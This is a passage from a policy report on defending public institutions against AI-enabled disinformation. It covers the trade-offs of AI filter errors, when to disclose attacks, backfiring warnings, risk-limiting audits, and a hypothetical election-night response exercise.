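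The invented numbers show why limiting the damage from a visible failure could reduce risk more than improving safeguards that are already good. With safeguards in place, the total risk was 59.5. Halving the chance of success again, from 1% to 0.5%, would reduce it to about 54.8, while halving the damage from a visible failure, from 10 to 5, would reduce it to about 34.8. An AI developer can't supply paper ballots, but it can tell an election office which kinds of attack its safeguards won't stop.

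### Would stricter filters silence critics?

One objection is that developers will respond by blocking anything that might lower trust in an institution. Filters already make mistakes in fields where the dangers are much easier to define. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad. A later, improved classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming.

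Anthropic deliberately set its filters to block some requests that were probably harmless, and it calls this a safety margin. This is tolerable for software because a blocked request goes to another model that can usually help. A similar margin for political speech would block some people complaining about the police or a hospital, the people an honest institution most needs to hear from.

The problem is worse because deceptive requests are rare. Suppose that a million requests criticise public institutions and that 100 of them come from deceptive campaigns. A filter that catches 90% of the deceptive requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the honest ones would stop 90 deceptive requests and 9,999 honest ones, or about 111 honest requests for every deceptive one. These figures are invented, but a real filter would also need a very low error rate to avoid blocking mostly honest critics. Those critics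 would have good reason to trust the AI company less, and perhaps also the institution it seemed to be protecting.

The objection that safeguards block honest critics is right about filters that look for criticism, but much weaker against filters that look for fabrication. An honest critic of a bank doesn't need a forged letter from the regulator, 40 invented customers or a fake recording of the chief executive. A model can decline to make these and still help the critic write the most damaging accurate article possible. It should also help critics who are angry, anonymous or wrong.

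Satire, fiction, and training exercises that need realistic fakes will cause disputes. In these cases the model could help with a version that is visibly labelled or refers to a fictional bank. Some honest users will still find these limits annoying.

Developers should have to show that their filters block deceptive requests without blocking honest ones. Testers could pair the two kinds of request, as Anthropic's election test did. Here, both kinds would be equally harsh and would target both governments and opposition parties. If a filter blocks none of 3,000 honest requests, the true rate at which it wrongly blocks requests like them is probably below 0.1%. Publishing that figure, with examples of any requests the filter wrongly blocked, would let critics check the claim.

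A filter this narrow will miss a lot of attackers, including those who write a false accusation without help and those who ask for accurate background and add the lie later. If a developer broadens the filter to stop them, it will mostly catch honest people, so the safety case should list these attacks as a remaining risk and include the resulting harm in G.

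## Responding without adding to the damage

Some attacks on trust will get past every safeguard, and the institution then has to decide what to tell the public. If it keeps quiet and a reporter finds out, people will reasonably suspect a cover-up. If it announces every fake and every failed break-in, it gives the attacker publicity and teaches people to expect fraud. It has to decide case by case, and it will decide better if it has agreed on a procedure beforehand.

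### Four questions before going public

1. How far has the claim or incident already spread?
2. How likely are people to find out anyway?
3. What could people do with a warning?
4. How sure is the institution about what happened and who did it?

Reach matters because a denial can introduce people to the rumour it denies. If 300 people have seen a false claim and the institution denies it at a press conference that reaches three million, nearly all of that audience will first hear the claim from the institution.

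The more likely a break-in is to be discovered, the more trust an institution risks by keeping quiet about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an announcement would lower deserved trust by two points, and that trust would fall by ten points if people learned later that the institution had kept quiet. Silence then does more damage on average if the chance of discovery is above 20%. If the warning also helps people protect themselves, and that is worth one point, the threshold falls to 10%. An attacker who wants to destroy trust will probably publicize a break-in, so the chance of discovery is often close to 100%.

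When the institution is at fault, announcing the fault does almost no damage, because only a loss of deserved trust counts as damage. The procedure can justify silence about a stranger's false rumour, or a short delay while engineers close a security hole, but not hiding the institution's own failure.

A warning is most useful when people can act on it. If voters hear that a text message gives the wrong polling place, they can check the address. A warning that unnamed foreigners want to undermine their confidence worries them without giving them anything to do.

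The fourth question has two parts, because an election office may know that its count is intact long before anyone knows who claimed otherwise. The office can announce that the count is intact without saying who made the false claim. After the Piazza Fontana bombing in 1969, the Milan police instead blamed anarchists within days.

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Few people have seen the claim and discovery is unlikely | Monitor it, save the evidence and draft a statement |
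| Few people have seen it but discovery is likely | Post a short factual note where people would look for one, without promoting it |
| One group is in danger or can protect itself | Tell that group directly, whatever the reach |
| The claim has spread widely | Make a public announcement that leads with the accurate information |
| The institution is at fault | Publish the fault, whatever the reach |

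### Judging reach with the Breakout Scale

As Brookings explains, analysts can use the Breakout Scale to judge an influence operation's impact without measuring whether the targets changed their behaviour. Ben Nimmo developed the scale while director of investigations at Graphika, a company that studies online networks.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One platform and one community |
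| Two | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media |
| Five | Celebrities or other very prominent people repeat it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or to calls for violence |

A sensible default is to stay publicly quiet about a false claim in Category One, prepare a response in Two, and answer in Three, early enough for newsrooms to include the institution's account. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a Category One case. From late 2025, a set of probably fake X accounts claimed that their ChatGPT data had been compromised. OpenAI linked the accounts to a Chinese operation and found no sign that the claim had spread beyond X or that any genuine account with a large following had repeated it, though the company has an interest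 in reporting that an attack on it failed. It published its findings in June 2026, after X appeared to have suspended the accounts. That timing makes sense because researchers got the evidence after the rumour had lost its chance to spread.

EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) compares six ways of assessing disinformation, of which only the Breakout Scale and EU DisinfoLab's own index have specific indicators, scores and thresholds. The Breakout Scale mostly measures reach, which in some cases is a poor guide to harm. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out that the scale works badly for operations that don't need a large audience, such as those that build relationships inside a community. A rumour that reaches only a bank's 50 largest depositors could close the bank, even though it would be in Category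 One, the scale's lowest category.

### How Canada decides what to tell voters

Since 2019, a panel of senior Canadian civil servants has decided whether to warn the public about interference during federal election campaigns. On 26 March 2026, the Government of Canada (2026) announced a revised protocol. Under its *Cabinet Directive on the Coordinated Response to Threats to Elections (CRTE)*, the panel has five officials, plus an outsider if the government can get the parties to agree on one. The panel decides by consensus and handles incidents only from the dissolution of Parliament until it is clear who will form the next government.

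The panel considers how badly an incident undermines a free and fair election, how much it could damage trust in the outcome, and how confident officials are in the intelligence. The Government of Canada's *Key Considerations for Panel Decisions* adds factors close to the four questions above, including reach, attribution, whether anyone has already debunked the information, and how near election day is. The threshold for an announcement is deliberately high. According to the government's *Keeping Canada's Election Free and Fair*, the panel also considers whether speaking out could help the attackers or influence the election. Before an announcement, the panel informs Elections Canada and gives the prime minister and the other party leaders the same briefing.

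The panel has quieter options too, such as warning a candidate or contacting a platform. The Privy Council Office's *Retrospective Report on the 45th General Election* (2025) describes how the panel used them in April 2025, under the earlier version of the protocol. Officials also held weekly media briefings throughout the campaign, where they could mention an incident without raising an alarm.

Canadian officials handled three incidents differently. Posts about Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, were getting high engagement on the Chinese platform WeChat, so officials publicly blamed China and published details in English, French and two forms of written Chinese. A network of websites was recycling Russian state media, but few people engaged with it, so officials described the tactic without identifying the network. An online campaign also targeted Joe Tay, a Conservative candidate whose arrest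 carried a reward from Chinese authorities. Officials at first discussed that kind of intimidation only in general terms, partly to protect his privacy. They named him on 21 April, a week before election day, because incidents had accumulated.

The reasoning in Tay's case was careful, but 21 April was also the last day of advance voting, and millions of Canadians had already cast their ballots. A rule based on engagement tends to produce late warnings. Officials might have done better to set a date at the start by which they would either disclose the campaign or record why they had not.

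Disclosure can also look partisan. In a parliamentary hearing recorded by openparliament.ca, one questioner complained that the WeChat release had played down generally positive posts about Carney. Nathalie Drouin, a panel member, replied that officials report inauthentic attempts to influence people. An office that exposes a campaign should therefore publish enough of the material for readers to see whom the campaign favoured.

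Wark notes in *Ottawa's Election Security Fix Is Too Little, Too Late* that the panel made no announcement in 2019, 2021 or 2025. He also criticises the new directive for dropping the independent review that used to follow each election. The panel will still publish its own report, but it is a poor judge of whether it was right to keep quiet.

### When warnings make people doubt the truth

Warnings about misinformation can have side effects even when they are justified. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken et al., 2024) tested three common responses to misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each participant saw two posts on an imitation of Facebook. Depending on the participant's group, the posts contained fact-checks, media-literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, either in the usual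 form or in one the researchers had tried to improve. A control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of two false and three true statements on a four-point scale.

In the United States, fact-checks that emphasised who had made a false claim lowered belief in the false statements by 0.35 points, but also in the true ones by 0.11. News coverage of misinformation lowered belief in the true statements by about 0.13 points. Results in Poland were similar, but no effects were statistically significant in Hong Kong. The "improved" versions of the fact-checks and coverage mostly did no better than the usual ones.

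The loss of 0.11 in belief in true news can outweigh the gain of 0.35 against false news, because most people see far more true news than false. If five items in every hundred are false (an invented figure) and the effects are the same for every item, the fact-check removes 5 × 0.35 = 1.75 points of mistaken belief and 95 × 0.11 = 10.45 points of accurate belief. The two effects balance only if about 24% of what people see is false. This is a crude count, because believing one dangerous lie about a vaccine can matter more than doubting ten minor facts.

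Two other results are reassuring. When Hoes and colleagues surveyed the Americans again a week later, all the effects had gone. Most of the interventions also had no detectable effect on trust in institutions such as the government, scientists and the traditional media. The side effect the researchers found was general doubt about information. An attacker might want that, but it isn't the same as distrust of an election office.

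Warnings about deepfakes produced larger effects. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, showed 1,396 Americans a video of an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional treatment. Half saw the real recording, and the other half saw a deepfake of it. Half of each group saw a warning above the video saying that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

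The warning made people more likely to call the deepfake fake, by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, but it also made them more likely to call the real recording fake, by 0.73 points. People became more suspicious without getting better at telling the two apart. In a second experiment, 1,925 people watched a genuine 2002 clip in which the Republican politician Mitt Romney promised to protect abortion rights. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was fake from 24% to 35%, and the share who agreed that Romney had ever supported access to abortion fell by 14 percentage points.

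Both experiments took place in 2020, with a warning directly above the video, and neither measured how long the effect lasted. Far more people have come across deepfakes since then, so the same warning might now have a weaker or stronger effect. Still, an election office that publishes real footage of the count probably shouldn't put a general warning about AI fakes next to it.

People may also learn little from general warnings. *Don’t Panic Yet* cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were already concerned about the use of AI to create fake content.

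### Corrections and training with fewer side effects

Newer research suggests that a warning's effect depends heavily on its content. Sacha Altay, Andrea De Angelis and Emma Hoes (2024) gave 3,919 Americans different media-literacy tips. Tips for spotting false news reduced belief in false stories, tips for recognising reliable news increased belief in true ones, and a mixture did both. The tips about reliable news also increased trust in traditional media. The mixture worked best when three-quarters of the stories were true, the most realistic proportion they tested.

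John Carey and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to increase trust in elections in experiments in the United States and Brazil. Some participants read in advance how officials keep elections secure, an approach called prebunking. Others read corrections from people with a political reason to say the opposite, such as politicians confirming that their own side had lost. Both approaches increased confidence in elections and reduced belief in fraud. A follow-up suggested that prebunking worked because of the facts about security rather than the warning that false claims were coming. An election office can publish those facts months before an election without mentioning attackers.

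Training can also teach people to recognise fakes. Researchers writing in The Conway Daily Sun report that written information and interactive games made people better at spotting deepfakes of politicians. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites a meta-analysis that found advance training makes people better overall at telling true from false. It also suggests that some of the added scepticism in earlier studies could come from how those studies were designed, for instance if participants saw more false items than true ones.

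Deepfakes can damage politicians' reputations even when viewers realise they are fake, according to experiments reported by PsyPost. Institutions therefore also need defences that don't depend on changing anyone's mind.

### Defences that work whatever the attacker wants

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controlling which AI capabilities developers build and release will get harder as more people can build them. Alongside such controls, they recommend societal adaptation, or reducing the harm from AI capabilities that people already have. Adaptation can take three forms: avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive, defence keeps that use from causing an initial harm, and remedy limits the further harm that follows. In their election example, criminalising interference is avoidance, tools for checking where a video came from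 are defence, and a transparent investigation is a remedy.

Threats of punishment work less well on attackers who want the publicity of a trial, so an institution facing them depends more on defence and remedy. Bernardi and colleagues list public awareness campaigns as a defence, but the deepfake experiments show how these can backfire. The same paper mentions rerunning an election as an extreme remedy when there is robust evidence of manipulation. Requiring that evidence is essential, because attackers would have a much stronger reason to cause scares if a scare alone could force a rerun.

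Deposit insurance makes it safe for savers to leave their money in a bank when they hear a rumour about it. About 4,000 American banks failed in 1933, and only nine insured banks failed in 1934, the first year of federal insurance, though the government had also closed the weakest banks and the economy was recovering. Partial cover works less well. When savers queued outside the British bank Northern Rock in 2007, the national scheme fully covered only the first £2,000, and the queues ended after the government guaranteed all of the bank's deposits. Rajkamal Iyer and Manju Puri (2012) studied a run on an Indian bank and found that insurance was only partly effective, since some insured savers withdrew their money anyway. Insurance can also encourage reckless banking, because savers who can't lose money have no reason to avoid reckless banks.

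Trading halts give people time to check a story before others sell because of it. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%. The hijacked AP account caused a fall of only about 1%, too little to trigger this rule. Halting a single company's shares while it confirms or denies an announcement is more useful against hoaxes. The evidence on market-wide halts is mixed. China introduced them in January 2016 and dropped them within a week, after traders appeared to rush to sell before the market closed. A halt is also public and dramatic, so some attackers would count it as a success.

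Paper ballots let officials settle a dispute about the count without asking anyone to trust a computer. In a risk-limiting audit, they compare a random sample of ballots with the machines' records and continue until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, or until they have counted everything by hand. With a 5% risk limit, an audit has at least a 95% chance of correcting a wrong result. If the winner leads by two percentage points and every sampled ballot matches its record, about 310 ballots are enough, whether 100,000 people voted or ten million. A half-point lead requires about 1,240.

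The mathematics guarantees that the audit will usually catch a wrong result, but the losing side may still not believe the audit. In survey experiments with about 2,000 Americans, Jacob Jaffe and colleagues (2024) found that confidence depended more on who ran an audit and how they announced it than on the size of the discrepancy it found. Georgia counted about five million ballots by hand in 2020 and confirmed Joe Biden's win, but many of Donald Trump's supporters still rejected the result. An election office should agree on the audit's rules and observers before anyone knows who will want to dispute the result.

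With a second channel for checking announcements, people can catch a false one before they act on it. In January 2024, someone hijacked the SEC's X account and announced that the regulator had approved a new kind of Bitcoin fund. The price of Bitcoin jumped by more than $1,000. About 15 minutes later, the SEC's chair used a personal account to say that the post was false. But both accounts were on X, and an attacker who had taken both could have confirmed the lie. A phone number that journalists already have would be a safer second channel.

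### Admitting real faults

Estonians can vote online using their national identity cards. In late August 2017, researchers told the government that about 750,000 of the cards had a security flaw, with local elections due in October. The government announced the flaw within about a week, said it knew of no attacks, and went ahead with online voting. About 186,000 people then voted online, nearly 32% of all voters, compared with 21% in the previous local elections. Online voting was already growing, and nobody can know what would have happened if the government had kept quiet, but the announcement clearly didn't cause the collapse officials might have feared. In November, the government suspended the affected cards' certificates until their owners updated them.

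The British Post Office took the opposite approach to faults in Horizon, the accounting software in its branches, which sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. For years the Post Office insisted that the software was reliable and prosecuted people who ran the branches. More than 900 of them were convicted in cases based on Horizon evidence, and some went to prison. A judge found in 2019 that the software had contained serious bugs, and compensation has since passed £1 billion. Nearly all of this damage came from the denial, because an accounting error does little harm if someone admits and corrects it in the first month.

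Candour can make people less likely to follow official advice in the short term. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes on how to describe a Covid vaccine. Openly describing a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't increase acceptance, and it lowered trust. An agency that wants people to believe it in the next emergency should be open about drawbacks, even if fewer people follow its advice in this one.

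An admission also makes the institution's later denials more credible, since people have seen that it doesn't deny everything.

### A false hacking claim, hour by hour

R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* separates falsehoods about candidates from falsehoods about how an election works. This hypothetical exercise uses the second kind. An election office has published a description of how it counts votes, agreed with reporters on a phone number, and authorized one duty officer to speak.

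At 9 pm, an hour after the polls close, a stranger posts that they have broken in and changed the totals. The post includes a screenshot, and about 400 people have seen it. The claim is in Category One, so the duty officer doesn't reply in public. She saves the post, alerts the platform and the state's security team, and asks the technicians to check the results page, then the voter database. She also asks a colleague from outside the web team to look for evidence that the claim is true. The stranger obviously wants attention, so the public will probably find out about the claim, and the officer starts drafting a statement.

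By 10 pm the claim has reached several communities on three platforms, and a local reporter has called. The claim is now in Category Three. The technicians have compared the results page with the signed paper totals from all 212 polling places, and they match. The office publishes this and adds that voters marked paper ballots, which remain under guard. It also says that it is still checking the voter database and will give an update at 11.30. The statement doesn't include the screenshot, a guess about the culprit or a lecture on fake news.

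If the technicians had found a real break-in, the office would have published that at 10 pm instead, along with what it affected and what it didn't.

A national broadcaster picks up the story at 11 pm, which puts it in Category Four. Then somebody notices that the results page had been down for ten minutes at 8.40. The cause was heavy traffic, and in the spring the office had turned down a proposal to buy more capacity. The press officer wants to leave this out of the 11.30 update because it will look bad. The duty officer includes it because it is a real fault and people are already inventing worse explanations. She also says that the database check isn't finished and promises the next update for 8 am.

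At 1 am, a security agency calls to say it has moderate confidence that a foreign government is responsible. Naming the government wouldn't help voters do anything differently, and the agency could be wrong. The office doesn't name a suspect in its statements and lets the agency decide when its evidence is good enough to publish.

The database check ends at 7 am with no sign of intrusion. The office announces this at 8 and invites observers from both parties to that week's audit. The winner leads by 1.5 points, so checking about 415 ballots will be enough if they all match. The losing candidate's observer rolls the dice that help select the ballots.

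Before polling day, the office asked a sample of voters whether they would accept a certified result that went against their side. Two weeks after the audit, it asks them again.
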